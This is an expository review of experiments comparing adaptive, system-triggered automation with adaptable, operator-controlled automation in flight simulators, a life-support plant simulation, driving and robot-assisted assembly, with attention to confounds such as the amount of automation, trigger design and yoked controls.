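# Methodological limits of experiments comparing adaptive and adaptable automation

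## Adaptive and adaptable automation and how they are tested

Adaptive and adaptable automation both allow the division of work between a person and a machine to change during the work. In adaptive automation the system decides when a task moves from one to the other, while in adaptable automation the operator decides. Designers of cockpits, control rooms and factory robots have to choose between the two or combine them. Design advice now relies on the few experiments, most of them small, that researchers have run since the early 1990s to compare the two.

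### Who moves the task

A pilot may have to keep a drifting marker on a target with a joystick, a task researchers call tracking, while she also watches warning lights, answers the radio and balances the fuel tanks. An onboard computer can do the tracking too. The automation is static if its share of the work does not change during use, as when the computer does the tracking for the whole flight or not at all. The automation is adaptive if software transfers the tracking to the computer when her aim deteriorates and returns it to her once she has recovered. The automation is adaptable if she has a switch and transfers the tracking when she sees fit. Each transfer, in either direction, is a control shift.

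Control can shift between pilot and computer for only part of a task. For example, the computer might hold the marker's height while the pilot steers it left and right. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a report for the US Navy, distinguished shifting a whole function from shifting part of one. The scheme also included changes in what a task demands of the pilot, such as letting her speak a command she used to enter by hand.

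A system "decides" only in the sense that a signal, called the trigger, sets off a rule in its software. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists the usual triggers: a set period of time, a critical event, a drop in the operator's performance, a physiological measure, or a model of the operator. For the pilot, the computer could take over the tracking every ten minutes, when a fire warning sounds, when her error passes a limit, when her heart rate suggests strain, or when a calculation puts her current mix of tasks above what people can usually manage. These systems are very different, but all of them count as adaptive automation. O'Hara and Higgins, writing for the US nuclear regulator, include the trigger in their definition and give poor task performance and high workload as examples.

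Allocation authority, meaning who may order a control shift, is separate from how much the machine does once it has the task. Sheridan (2011) set out to sharpen this distinction in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*. The authority can rest with the system, with the operator, or with the operator after the system has made a suggestion.

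The literature inconsistently classifies systems that suggest a change in automation and let the operator accept or decline. Morrison's definition of adaptive automation covers systems that switch themselves on with or without the pilot's explicit consent. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, November 2025) reported a US Army experiment that compared "forced" handoffs with "voluntary" ones, in which the system recommended a shift and the pilot accepted or declined. Pilots have more say in voluntary handoffs than in forced ones, but they are still responding to a prompt rather than running the automation on their own judgement. Results about voluntary handoffs are therefore evidence about suggestions, and only indirectly about adaptable automation.

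Researchers disagree on how to classify even the ordinary autopilot. *What to Automate* (2013) classes it as adaptable automation, since the pilot can change its level at any time. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a literature review for the Army, class it as static because it does a fixed job once the pilot has switched it on. By the definitions above it is adaptable, since the pilot reassigns the task during the flight. A finding that some scheme "beat static automation" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the static condition was.

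### The case for each side

The argument for adaptive automation is that pilots need help most when they have the least attention to spare for switching it on. For example, a pilot may need the computer to take over tracking when radio calls, warning lights and a fuel fault arrive together. The National Academies note that operators can become too busy to change the level of automation themselves. The Army review by Vogl and colleagues adds that choosing a level is another task for an already overtaxed pilot.

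An adaptable system relies on the operator to change the level of automation, so it cannot help a pilot who is unconscious. Some US Air Force fighters carry an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over the flight controls when the aircraft is about to hit terrain. The National Academies describe it as an example of adaptive automation that has saved lives, though they add that it may make pilots complacent.

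The argument for adaptable automation mostly concerns the moments around a shift of control. A pilot who orders a shift knows that it is coming and can prepare. If the computer returns the tracking task to her without warning, perhaps while she is tuning a radio, she first has to work out where the marker is and which way it is drifting. An operator who decides when control shifts should therefore keep better situation awareness, meaning that she perceives and understands the system's current state and can foresee what comes next. She should also feel more in control. Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski (2025), in *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, connect this with a long line of work psychology that treats autonomy as a basic need, one that production jobs often leave unmet.

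The drawback is that the pilot has to manage the automation. To use the switch well, she has to notice that she is falling behind, judge that the computer would do better, hand over the tracking, and remember afterwards whether she or the computer is doing it.

Both arguments are plausible, but they lead to opposite predictions about workload, the demand that a task places on the operator. Adaptive automation removes a decision and so should lower workload. But an unexpected shift forces the operator to stop and catch up, which may add more workload than pressing a switch would. Reasoning alone cannot settle which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on how fast things happen. A pilot two seconds from hitting the ground should not have to weigh her options. The answer is much less obvious for half an hour of routine tracking that alternates slowly between busy and quiet periods,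 and nearly all of the laboratory work concerns situations of this slower kind.

### Where the ideas came from

Under static automation, people who only watch a machine tend to watch it badly, lose track of its state and lose practice, so they do poorly when it fails and they have to take over. One remedy was to give them back some of the work from time to time. In 1988, William Rouse set out a framework for what he called adaptive aiding. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* describes it as relying mainly on monitoring of human performance and online assessment, so that a system could compare the demands of a task with the person's remaining capacity.

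Military aviation took up the idea because fighter pilots had more information than they could process in the time available. The Navy programme behind Morrison's report was in about its fourth year in 1993. It aimed to keep the pilot's workload near an optimal level by moving tasks between pilot and computer, and it produced 13 provisional design principles. Its researchers also listed "operator versus computer control" among the topics to investigate, and one of the report's seven papers is about that question. The comparison between adaptive and adaptable automation is therefore about as old as the experimental field.

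In a short review, *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, the human factors researcher Gloria Calhoun (2022) found about ten papers on adaptive automation for every one on adaptable automation, according to Berretta and colleagues. She called direct comparisons, meaning experiments with both an adaptive and an adaptable condition, "particularly scant". In her reading, the few that exist favour adaptable automation on preference, task performance and, against the usual expectation, perceived workload. Berretta and colleagues chose the title of their own experiment as a reply to hers.

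The ten-to-one ratio of papers means that most of the evidence for adaptive automation comes from studies that compared it with static automation or manual control. Such studies can show that shifting the tracking task between the operator and the automation helps, but not that the system, rather than the operator, should decide when to shift it. The ratio only counts papers, so it is not evidence that either approach works better.

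### What happens in an experiment

In a typical direct comparison, researchers recruit a few dozen people, train them on a simulator, and have them work through blocks of simulated duty that last some minutes each. In the adaptive condition a trigger moves a task to the computer and back, while in the adaptable condition the participant does this with a switch. The study may also include a static or manual condition as a baseline. The researchers often make the automation fail at some point to see whether participants notice. They then compare scores and questionnaire answers across the conditions.

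Experimenters can arrange the conditions in two ways. In the Army experiment, each of 24 pilots went through every condition, so each pilot's performance could be compared across conditions. This removes the effect of skill differences between pilots, but people improve with practice and get tired, so the order of the conditions matters. Berretta and colleagues instead compared groups, dividing 27 participants among a static, an adaptive and an adaptable version of a robot that helped them assemble a gearbox. This design avoids order effects, but differences between the people in each group can affect the results.

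Two simulators recur. The Multi-Attribute Task Battery, or MATB, is a program that the American space agency NASA created more than thirty years ago, and the running example of the pilot comes more or less straight from its screen. The person at the desk does four things at once:

- **System monitoring:** press the matching button when one of four lights comes on.
- **Communications:** listen for one's own call sign among the radio messages, then set the radio, channel and frequency that the voice gives.
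- **Tracking:** use a joystick to hold a randomly drifting circle over a central square.
- **Resource management:** switch pumps on and off to keep two draining fuel tanks at 2,000 units, while some of the pumps fail.

These tasks are easy separately but hard together, and researchers can make them harder by speeding up the drift or adding radio calls. In *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024) count it as an advantage that non-pilots can learn the tasks easily, because few laboratories have access to pilots. This is also why so many participants are students.

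The battery exists in many versions, which automate different tasks. In NASA's original, the computer could take over tracking and resource management. In NASA's 2011 update, it could take over only tracking. The Army's version can automate all four tasks, at a reliability level the experimenter sets, and it allows forced handovers during which the operator cannot take the task back. Two experiments that use the MATB may therefore have little in common beyond the screen layout.

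AutoCAMS, the other test bed, is an automated version of the Cabin Air Management System. It simulates a small process plant, the life-support system of a spacecraft. The computer keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits while the participant supervises. When a fault occurs, such as a stuck valve or a leaking tank, the participant must find it, keep the cabin air safe in the meantime and order the right repair. The participant also has smaller duties, such as logging readings at fixed times. Researchers can vary how much of the fault handling the computer does, and this share shifts in studies of adaptive or adaptable automation. The work resembles that of a control room more than that of a cockpit, because it involves little manual control and a good deal of diagnosis.

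The measures are fairly standard. The simulator records reaction times, tracking error, how far the fuel strays from its target, and how long a fault goes undiagnosed. Most researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, on which participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The MATB simulation has to pause while they fill it in, so the Army version adds a single rating from 1 to 10 that pops up at intervals and gives the operator ten seconds to respond.

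Situation awareness is harder to measure. In the best-known method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks the participant questions that test perception (how full was the left tank?), understanding (what does that imply?) and prediction (what will happen in the next minute?). The questions give an objective score but interrupt the work.

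Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire about how dependable the automation seemed. Some also record reliance, meaning how much the participant left to the automation. The two can differ, since a busy operator may rely on automation that she does not much trust.

### Four questions about any result

Suppose twenty people fly the pilot's simulator under both schemes, and their tracking is better on average with the adaptable one. A designer needs to check four things before acting on that result. Methodologists' names for them come largely from the psychologists Donald Campbell and Thomas Cook.

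Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether an observed difference is real. Another twenty people might have produced no difference, or the opposite one. A small experiment can also easily miss a difference that exists.

An experiment has internal validity when it rules out explanations other than the factor it meant to vary, which here is who decides when the computer does the tracking. Participants given the switch might leave the tracking to the computer for twenty minutes out of thirty, while the adaptive rule gives it to the computer for only ten. Tracking would then be better with the switch because the computer did more of it, regardless of who decided.

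Construct validity here means how well the tested trigger and switch represent adaptive and adaptable automation in general. If the trigger was a crude error limit that fired late, the result may be weak evidence about a system that can anticipate a busy period. Likewise, results from a switch buried in a menu may not apply to one that is easy to reach. An experiment may show beyond doubt that its switch caused better performance than its trigger, but that doesn't establish that adaptable automation is better than adaptive automation.

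External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks, places and lengths of time. Laboratory control tends to make cause easier to establish but to weaken external validity, because the things an experimenter removes from the cockpit to keep the comparison clean are often things a working pilot has to deal with. In related research on how much to automate, Jamieson and Skraaning objected on these grounds to a well-known pooled analysis from 2014, because most of its 18 studies were laboratory multitasking experiments and only four included non-students.

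## What the direct comparisons found

Researchers have compared adaptive and adaptable automation on flight-task simulators, a simulated life-support plant, a driving simulator and a workbench with a real robot, but they have not established which is better. Adaptive automation did better on some measures and adaptable automation on others, and often the researchers detected no difference.

The experiments also differ in what changed. In some, a whole task moved between person and computer. In others, the person kept the task and only a machine setting changed, such as the robot's speed. In two, the system proposed a shift and the operator made the final decision.

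### Moving a task between person and computer

Hilburn, Molloy, Wong and Parasuraman, at the Catholic University of America, made one of the first attempts at a direct comparison, in a paper in Morrison's 1993 report for the US Navy. They pointed out that there was little or no evidence on whether operators should control the shifts in automation, or at least consent to them, though many designers at the time took for granted that they should.

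Their participants worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery for four 20-minute sessions. They always did the monitoring and fuel tasks by hand, and only the tracking task could be handed to the computer. In two sessions the participant chose when to hand it over, and in the other two the computer triggered the handover. After each handover the computer tracked without error for exactly two minutes and then returned the task. The adaptable version therefore let participants choose when to give the tracking away but not when to take it back.

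Hilburn and colleagues tried to rule out two other explanations for any difference. A computer that takes over without notice might do worse simply because it surprises people, so an on-screen message warned participants shortly before each computer-ordered shift. A computer might also order shifts more or less often than a person would. The researchers therefore used a method called yoking, in which they recorded when one participant ordered shifts and had the computer repeat that sequence for another participant.

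Participants were willing to use the automation and switched between 3 and 10 times per session. Performance suffered slightly whoever ordered the switches, but less when the participant did. It also got worse as the number of switches rose, so the researchers warned against systems that switch too often. These trends came from a preliminary analysis, and Hilburn and colleagues reported neither the number of participants nor a significance test for the trends, so this is weak evidence for operator control.

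Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, used a very different trigger, the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In their first experiment, EEG signals switched the tracking task between automatic and manual while the participant also monitored gauges and managed fuel. In the second, participants switched it themselves.

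Participants knew the gauge settings better and reported less workload with the adaptive system, and those who controlled the automation themselves managed the fuel less well. In the first experiment, the researchers also varied the reliability of the system-monitoring task and sorted participants by "complacency potential", meaning how readily a person assumes that automation is working and stops checking it. The participants high in complacency potential had the better knowledge of the gauges. One would expect them to neglect the gauges most, so the adaptive system may have helped the people who needed it most.

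Bailey and colleagues concluded that brain-based systems "may" improve awareness at the level of perception while reducing workload. They tested each system in a separate experiment, so comparing the systems means comparing results across experiments.

In 2012, researchers compared two adaptive systems with an adaptable one on AutoCAMS, the life-support simulation. One adaptive system shifted control when particular events occurred, and the other responded to the participant's performance. Each of the 36 participants used only one of the three systems, an average of 12 per group. They trained for three hours, then took a four-hour test, partly in quiet and partly under noise intended to create stress.

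None of the three systems clearly led to better performance. Participants with the adaptable system managed the plant more actively and reported more self-confidence than those with either adaptive system. Those with the performance-triggered system reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups.

The event-triggered group did not have these complaints. If the researchers had tested only one adaptive system, their workload result would have depended on which one they picked. They described the adaptable system's advantages as marginal, but added that it might also be easier to design.

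Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022), in *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle*, discuss an experiment with the same three kinds of system and the same result for workload. A possible explanation for the performance trigger's poor results is that the trigger in that experiment was not sensitive enough, so it rarely ordered a shift and gave operators little relief.

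In one experiment, participants found an adaptive system more work than an adaptable one and liked it less, because its rules for changing the level of automation seemed confusing or inappropriate. When participants could set the level themselves, they often chose the highest level and had little left to do. Low workload under adaptable automation can therefore mean that the operator has handed nearly all of the work to the system.

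Kidwell, Calhoun, Ruff and Parasuraman compared adaptive and adaptable automation in a 2012 conference paper on operators who supervise several autonomous vehicles. According to Berretta and colleagues' summary, adaptable automation can make operators less complacent, more attentive and more confident, and can improve performance, but it can also add to their workload. Kidwell and colleagues concluded that adaptive automation might therefore be more effective overall. Calhoun favoured adaptable automation in her 2022 review.

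### Changing how a machine behaves

In the experiment by Melman and colleagues, participants did all the driving themselves in a simulated car. The experiment varied the steering gain, which determines how far the front wheels turn for a given turn of the steering wheel. A low gain makes it easier to hold a straight line at speed, while a high gain spares the driver large steering movements in sharp bends. A car with variable gain could change it automatically or when the driver presses a button.

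Twenty-four licensed drivers aged 22 to 30, 20 of them men, drove the same 14.3 km road under four conditions: a low gain, a high gain, a gain that the car changed by itself, and a gain that they could change with a button. The order varied between drivers. The speed stayed at 100 km/h, so each drive took about nine minutes. The road went through slow traffic, along an empty straight and through a series of curves. Drivers first had two practice runs of two and a half minutes, then two more minutes of practice before each condition.

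The car changed its gain at three places the researchers had picked beforehand: where the traffic became dense, where it thinned out again, and 100 metres before the curves. The trigger was therefore the car's position on the road, not the driver's state. In the driver-set condition, an arrow on the dashboard recommended a change at the same three places, but drivers could ignore it and change the gain whenever they liked.

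Drivers changed the gain 5.5 times on average, while the car changed it three times. One driver changed it 12 times. About ten drivers switched to the high gain for the curves before the arrow appeared. About five were slow to switch back after the dense traffic and seem to have missed or ignored the arrow.

Both versions worked better than a fixed gain that was wrong for the stretch of road. In the curves, drivers reported less effort and kept to their lane better with the automatic version than when they set the gain themselves. Effort ratings in the traffic section did not differ reliably between the two versions, and neither did overall workload on the NASA Task Load Index.

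Melman and colleagues give two reasons for the result in the curves. Some drivers spent part of the time in the wrong gain, including one who took all the curves with the low gain. Drivers also had to work out when they could switch and then press the button, which they usually did between curves.

Drivers did not all prefer the version that helped them most. Twelve ranked the automatic version first among the four conditions, but ten ranked it third or last. Nine ranked the driver-set version first, and only four ranked it third or last. When they had to choose between the two, 13 wanted to change the gain themselves and 11 wanted to leave it to the car. Melman and colleagues suspect that some drivers disliked unpredictable changes or having no choice.

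They list several reasons for caution. Their drivers were young, mostly male students who drove little. The speed never varied, and the shift points were preprogrammed. People may also be more likely to follow a dashboard arrow in a simulator than in their own car.

Berretta and colleagues varied the speed of a robot that helped people assemble a gearbox. The robot held the gears and placed the heavier parts while the participant inserted shafts and bearings and tightened nuts. In the adaptive version, a camera tracked the participant's head and hands, and software recalculated the robot's speed five times a second. The robot moved at full speed when the person was more than 75 cm away, slowed as the distance shrank, and stopped at 25 cm.

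In the adaptable version, the participant used three buttons to set the robot to 30, 65 or 100 per cent of full speed, starting at 65. In the static version, the robot always ran at 65 per cent. Everyone assembled one gearbox by hand and then four with the robot, in a session of about an hour.

The researchers recruited 31 people but dropped four after checking whether participants had perceived the robot's speed control as intended. That left 10 in the static group, 11 in the adaptable group and only 6 in the adaptive group.

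The groups differed most clearly in how long the robot's part of an assembly took, from its first movement to its last. The average was 320 seconds with the adaptive robot, 381 with the adaptable one and 446 with the static one, and all three differences were statistically significant. Berretta and colleagues admit that the comparison with the static robot is somewhat "unfair", because that robot could never go faster than 65 per cent. The duration also depends directly on how fast the robot moved, so it is a poor measure of how well people worked with the robot. Participants with the buttons changed the speed only about once on average.

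In the questionnaire, average flow, meaning absorption in the work, was 8.5 on an 11-point scale with the adaptive robot, 6.9 with the adaptable one and 4.7 with the static one. Average autonomy, in the same order, was 2.2, 2.5 and 1.2 on a five-point scale. These answers are easy to misread as showing that adaptive automation gives people a sense of flow while adaptable automation gives them autonomy.

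But the significant differences here were all between one of the flexible robots and the static one. The adaptive group reported more flow than the static group and felt that the workplace suited them better. The adaptable group reported more autonomy and higher task demands than the static group.

The higher demands are not necessarily a drawback of the adaptable robot either. Participants rated them on a seven-point scale from "too low" through "exactly right" to "too high". The adaptable group averaged 2.5 and the adaptive group 1.8, so both found the work too easy, the adaptable group slightly less so.

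Satisfaction, perceived safety and the robot's perceived intelligence did not differ reliably among the groups. The paper reports a much lower safety score for the adaptive group (3.61) than for the other two (4.66 and 4.75). The 3.61 is probably a misprint, because it would make the average over all participants 4.46, and the paper reports 4.69.

Trust in the robot rose during the experiment, but the groups started at different levels. Before anyone had worked with the robot, average trust was 4.4 in the adaptive group, 4.0 in the adaptable group and 3.2 in the static group. Berretta and colleagues present the whole study as exploratory. They made no predictions and did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed.

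### Suggesting a shift or imposing it

Hilburn and colleagues also tested whether giving the operator a veto helps. They had found that people supervise automated monitoring badly. Participants who monitored by hand detected about 75 per cent of malfunctions, while those backing up an unreliable automatic monitor detected about 32 per cent. After ten minutes of manual monitoring in the middle of the work, participants detected about 60 per cent of malfunctions in the next automated block, compared with about 30 per cent among those who had used the automation throughout.

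The researchers then asked whether it matters who decides on this return to manual work. Participants completed nine 10-minute blocks in one of three groups. The first group always went back to manual monitoring in the fifth block. In the second, the system returned the task if the participant had detected fewer than 57 per cent of malfunctions. The third group had the same rule, but participants could refuse the return.

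The benefit of a period of manual work again seemed to last for several blocks, and no group had a clear advantage. The analysis was unfinished, and Hilburn and colleagues did not report group sizes.

Vogl and colleagues returned to the question with a system that could switch all four tasks in the Army's version of the battery between manual and automated control. A computer model of workload triggered the switches. The researchers had scored all 192 possible combinations of task demands in advance, so the software could estimate workload over the past ten seconds and project it five seconds ahead. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the software selected the task whose automation was expected to reduce workload the most. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, it selected a task to return to manual control.

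The pilot could not prevent or undo a forced handoff. When handoffs were voluntary, the switch for a task turned red or green to suggest a handoff.

The 24 pilots had flown about 2,590 hours on average. They had to score at least 60 per cent on every task in training before they could continue, and they practised briefly with each version. Each then completed four 10-minute blocks, one for each combination of the two kinds of handoff and two kinds of display. The "opaque" display had only the switches, and the "transparent" display added a panel that showed the workload estimate and the limits.

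The automation scored about 80 per cent on the tasks it controlled, except tracking, where it scored 85 per cent. The researchers chose this level to match or slightly beat a novice, so that pilots would not gain by automating everything. The scores measure how well the automation did each task, not how often it failed outright.

The kind of handoff did not reliably affect workload (p = .205). Average scores on the NASA Task Load Index were between 59.9 and 62.2 out of 100 in all four conditions. One performance score, on the radio task, did differ. Pilots averaged 62 and 77 with voluntary handoffs, and 48 and 41 with forced ones.

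The results for situation awareness were more mixed than the report's summary suggests. Comprehension was clearly better with voluntary handoffs (0.85 with the opaque display and 0.82 with the transparent one) than with forced handoffs (0.70 and 0.57). But one of the comprehension questions was which tasks had been automatic in the previous round. A pilot who has just approved a shift is likely to remember it, so the scores may partly reflect having made the decision.

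The result was reversed for perception, where pilots with forced handoffs correctly answered more questions about the current state of the display (0.62 and 0.66 against 0.51 and 0.60, p = .020). The kind of handoff had no reliable overall effect on projection, the ability to foresee what comes next (p = .760).

Vogl and colleagues give contradictory accounts of how the display affected projection. In the text, they write that the opaque display improved it, but in their table the averages for projection are lower with the opaque display (0.21 and 0.36) than with the transparent one (0.72 and 0.54).

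The finding that transparency raised workload has the same problem. It rests mainly on the scores for multitasking efficiency and system monitoring, but by the scoring rule printed with the table, both were better with the transparent display. The report advises designers to use opaque displays by default, but they should not follow that advice until someone resolves the contradiction.

The table also suggests that the effect of the handoff depends on the display. Voluntary handoffs were associated with better projection than forced ones when the display was opaque, but worse projection when it was transparent.

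Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handoffs increase trust. Their combined trust measures differed between the two kinds of handoff (p = .002), but neither part of the questionnaire on which pilots reported their trust differed reliably.

The only single measure that differed was how much pilots looked at the fuel task while the computer was doing it. They spent 12 to 14 per cent of their viewing time on it when handoffs were voluntary and 18 to 33 per cent when they were forced. The researchers take less looking as a sign of more trust, but it could also be a sign of complacency, since the automation was far from perfect.

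Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of 24 pilots was small, that trust may develop over longer periods than they tested, and that the battery does not reproduce the stress and stakes of a real mission.

### The results side by side

In the table, "system" means that the system ordered the shift, and "operator" means that the person did or had the final say.

| Experiment | People, design and time | Trigger and reliability | Result |
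|---|---|---|---|
| Hilburn and colleagues in Morrison, tracking | Number not stated; everyone used both schemes; four 20-minute sessions | Computer repeated another participant's shifts, after a warning; automation made no errors | Operator: slightly smaller loss of performance. Preliminary, no test reported |
| Hilburn and colleagues in Morrison, monitoring | Number not stated; three groups; nine 10-minute blocks | Fixed time, or detection below 57%, with or without a veto; automation missed some malfunctions | No clear advantage for any group. Preliminary |
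| Bailey and colleagues | Two experiments, one for each system | EEG signals; high or low reliability on the monitoring task | System: better gauge awareness, less workload. Operator: worse fuel management |
| AutoCAMS experiment, 2012 | 36 people in three groups; 3 hours of training, 4-hour test | Events, or the participant's performance | No clear difference in performance. Operator: more active management, more confidence. Performance trigger: more workload, fatigue and anxiety |
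| Melman and colleagues | 24 drivers, all in four conditions; 5 minutes of practice plus 2 per condition; four drives of about 9 minutes | Three fixed places on the road; gain always changed as programmed | System: less effort and better lane-keeping in curves. Overall workload level; preference split 11 to 13 |
| Berretta and colleagues | 27 people: 10 static, 11 adaptable, 6 adaptive; one gearbox by hand, four with the robot | Distance between person and robot; tracking errors of up to about 0.2 m | System: shorter robot cycles. No reliable difference between the two in flow, autonomy, fit or demands |
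| Vogl and colleagues | 24 Army pilots, all in four conditions; 60% pass mark in training; four 10-minute blocks | Modelled workload; automation scored about 80%, or 85% on tracking | Operator: better comprehension and radio scores, less checking of the fuel task. System: better perception. Workload and self-rated trust level |

The results conflict most clearly on workload. Bailey's participants reported lower workload with adaptive automation than with adaptable automation, and so did Melman's drivers in the curves, though not for the drive as a whole. On AutoCAMS, people reported higher workload when a performance trigger switched the automation than when they switched it themselves. Vogl's pilots reported about the same workload either way. Calhoun read the literature as favouring adaptable automation on perceived workload, but at most some of these results support her.

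When one scheme led to better task performance, it was usually on a single task or stretch of road. Adaptive automation did better on fuel management and on curves, and adaptable automation did better on radio calls. None of the experiments found an advantage for either scheme across all the tasks people performed.

In the two experiments that tested situation awareness directly, people knew more about what the instruments currently showed when the system ordered the shifts. The experiments seem to contradict each other because Bailey and colleagues favour the system and Vogl and colleagues favour the operator, but the operator's advantage in Vogl and colleagues' Army experiment was in comprehension rather than perception.

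The experiments agree more on how people feel about deciding for themselves when to switch the automation. In the AutoCAMS experiment, people were more confident when they controlled the switch, and none of the other experiments found that people felt more confident or more autonomous when the system decided. Even so, people did not always want that control, and Melman's drivers were nearly evenly split.

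Melman's driving experiment and Berretta's gearbox assembly experiment also tested automation that never changed, and both adaptive and adaptable automation had advantages over it. Drivers reported less effort with either variable gain than with a fixed gain that did not suit the road, and the robot finished its part of the assembly sooner in both flexible versions than in the static one.

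## Whether the experiments isolate who decides

The advice designers draw from the direct comparisons depends on the argument that the two conditions differed only in who had authority to allocate tasks, so that difference caused the difference in participants' results.

An experiment shows that who controls the automation affects the results if the results differed by more than chance and the conditions differed only in who had control. Whether the first premise can be established depends mostly on sample size. The second is false for most of these experiments. When researchers give participants control, they usually also change how much the computer does, when it does it, and how much effort participants spend managing the automation. Results in the adaptive condition also depend on how well its trigger chooses when to change the automation.

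### How much automation, and how many shifts

The amount of automation affects people no matter who controls it. In a 1997 experiment, David Kaber switched automation on and off at times he had fixed in advance. Longer automated periods seemed to lower people's ratings of their mental workload, according to *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002). So if people leave automation on for longer in an adaptable system than an adaptive system would, they may report less workload even if having the choice has no effect.

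The number of shifts matters too. *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001), a NASA report, describes two small experiments in which a tracking task alternated between computer and person on a fixed cycle of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Six pilots tracked best on the 15-second cycle and rated the workload about the same on all three. In the later experiment, nine people also tracked best on the 15-second cycle but found it more work. The schedule decided every shift, so the cycle length alone produced these effects.

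In the driving experiment by Melman and colleagues, drivers changed the steering gain almost twice as often as the car did, so the conditions differed in both who decided and how often the gain changed. The amount of automation can also vary a great deal within one adaptive condition. In Kaber and colleagues' experiment, the computer helped with simulated air traffic control whenever a participant's score on a second task fell too far. One participant got no help in two 20-minute trials.

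Kaber and colleagues recorded the share of time under automation and the number of shifts. A direct comparison needs both figures for each condition. Without them, nobody can tell whether a result came from who decided or from how much the computer did.

### Running the switch, and knowing what comes next

Adaptable automation by definition requires the operator to decide when to switch, and deciding takes attention. The rest of the effort of switching comes from the particular button. A button that is slow to reach adds work that a better one would remove, and an experiment with only one button cannot separate this work from the effort of deciding.

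Operators always know when a shift in automation is coming if they make it themselves, but in adaptive conditions the designer decides whether to warn them. Hilburn and colleagues gave a warning, while Kaber and colleagues gave none. If people do worse with unannounced shifts than with shifts they make themselves, the cause may be the missing warning, which a designer can add without letting operators decide when to shift.

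### What "adaptive" has meant

The adaptive conditions in the direct comparisons share little except that the system initiated the shifts. Bailey and colleagues triggered shifts with an EEG signal, the 2012 AutoCAMS experiment with plant events or drops in performance, Vogl and colleagues with modelled workload, Melman and colleagues with the car's position on the road, and Berretta and colleagues with the person's distance from a robot.

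These triggers respond to different things. An event trigger fires whether or not the operator is coping, and only for events that the designers foresaw. A performance trigger fires only after performance has dropped. A workload model that scores only task demands gives a novice and an expert the same help. The robot's distance rule does not depend on how busy the person is.

The same sensor can trigger opposite changes in control. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, had 31 people drive a simulated car while changing CDs at set moments. In one condition, the computer took over the steering when an eye tracker detected that the driver had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds. In another, the computer steered by default and handed control back to the driver on the same signal. Cabrall and colleagues point out that car makers commonly hand control back to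 inattentive drivers.

Drivers kept to their lane better, on average and at their worst moment, when the computer backed them up than when they steered alone throughout. They also reported the least workload with the backup. When the computer handed the steering back, their largest error was greater than with the backup, and they found the system less acceptable. Both systems are adaptive, so the result of a comparison with an adaptable system could depend on which one the researchers picked, as with the two AutoCAMS triggers.

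The calculation behind a trigger can also affect the results. Prinzel and colleagues explain that an earlier NASA system reacted to whether the EEG measure of engagement had gone up or down since the last reading, so it could take work away from a drowsy person who had become slightly less drowsy. A later version, which compared the reading with the person's own baseline, did more to improve performance and moderate workload.

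"Voluntary" also has more than one meaning. Vogl and colleagues used it to mean accepting or declining a suggestion, which they call autonomy by consent. Their design is one of the better ones for the narrower question of whether pilots should have a veto, because the same model triggered the handoffs in both conditions. But pilots who can decline a handoff may end up with a different amount of automation from pilots who can't, so even in this design the amount can vary along with authority.

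Comparing whole systems is enough for a designer who intends to build one of the two systems tested, because the experiment shows her which did better, whatever the reason. But most designers will use a different trigger, switch and task, so the result is useful to them only if the researchers know which feature of the systems produced it.

### Yoked controls

Researchers can hold the amount of automation constant with a yoked control, as Hilburn and colleagues did, by giving one participant the schedule of shifts that another produced. Both get the same shifts at the same times, but the schedule responds only to the person who produced it. If that person does better, it is probably because the shifts came when she needed them.

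Prinzel and colleagues used this design with 36 students, 12 in each of three groups. The students did the tracking task from the Multi-Attribute Task Battery while counting high tones among low ones. For the adaptive group, software computed an engagement index from the EEG every two seconds by dividing the power of the faster brain rhythms by that of the slower ones. The computer took over the tracking when the index rose above the student's baseline and gave it back when the index fell below. Each student in the yoked group received the same schedule of shifts as a student in the adaptive group. The third group received a random schedule with about as many shifts.

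Tracking error averaged 8.6 in the adaptive group, 11.1 in the yoked group and 10.5 in the random group. The adaptive group's workload ratings on the NASA Task Load Index averaged 63.7, compared with about 88 in the other groups. The difference in tracking error only just reached statistical significance, but the workload difference was large. The same shifts thus seem to have helped more when they fitted the person's state.

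Every student also did a 16-minute trial with the rule reversed, in which the computer took over the tracking when engagement was low. The system still decided, using the same electrodes and index. With the normal rule, the adaptive group averaged 94.3 on the tone count, against 87.3 for their yoked partners. With the reversed rule, the adaptive group averaged 83.3 and no longer did better than the others. So the effect of having the system decide depended heavily on the rule it followed.

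The normal rule produced about 69 shifts in 16 minutes, one every 14 seconds. Tasks would switch back and forth that fast in few real cockpits, so the finding may not carry over to slower systems. Prinzel's (1998) dissertation, *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*, appears to describe the same experiment, so the two should count as one piece of evidence.

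A related experiment came out differently. Freeman (2000), in *Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters*, a report to NASA, had students spend 40 minutes watching pairs of lines flash on a screen and looking for slightly taller ones. The EEG index set whether the lines appeared 6, 20 or 60 times a minute. By the end, participants whose task sped up when their engagement fell were doing better than those with the reversed rule, but so were their yoked partners, whose own EEG had no influence on the task. Freeman suggested that the pattern of changes might itself produce a useful level of arousal, and added that this would need to be replicated.

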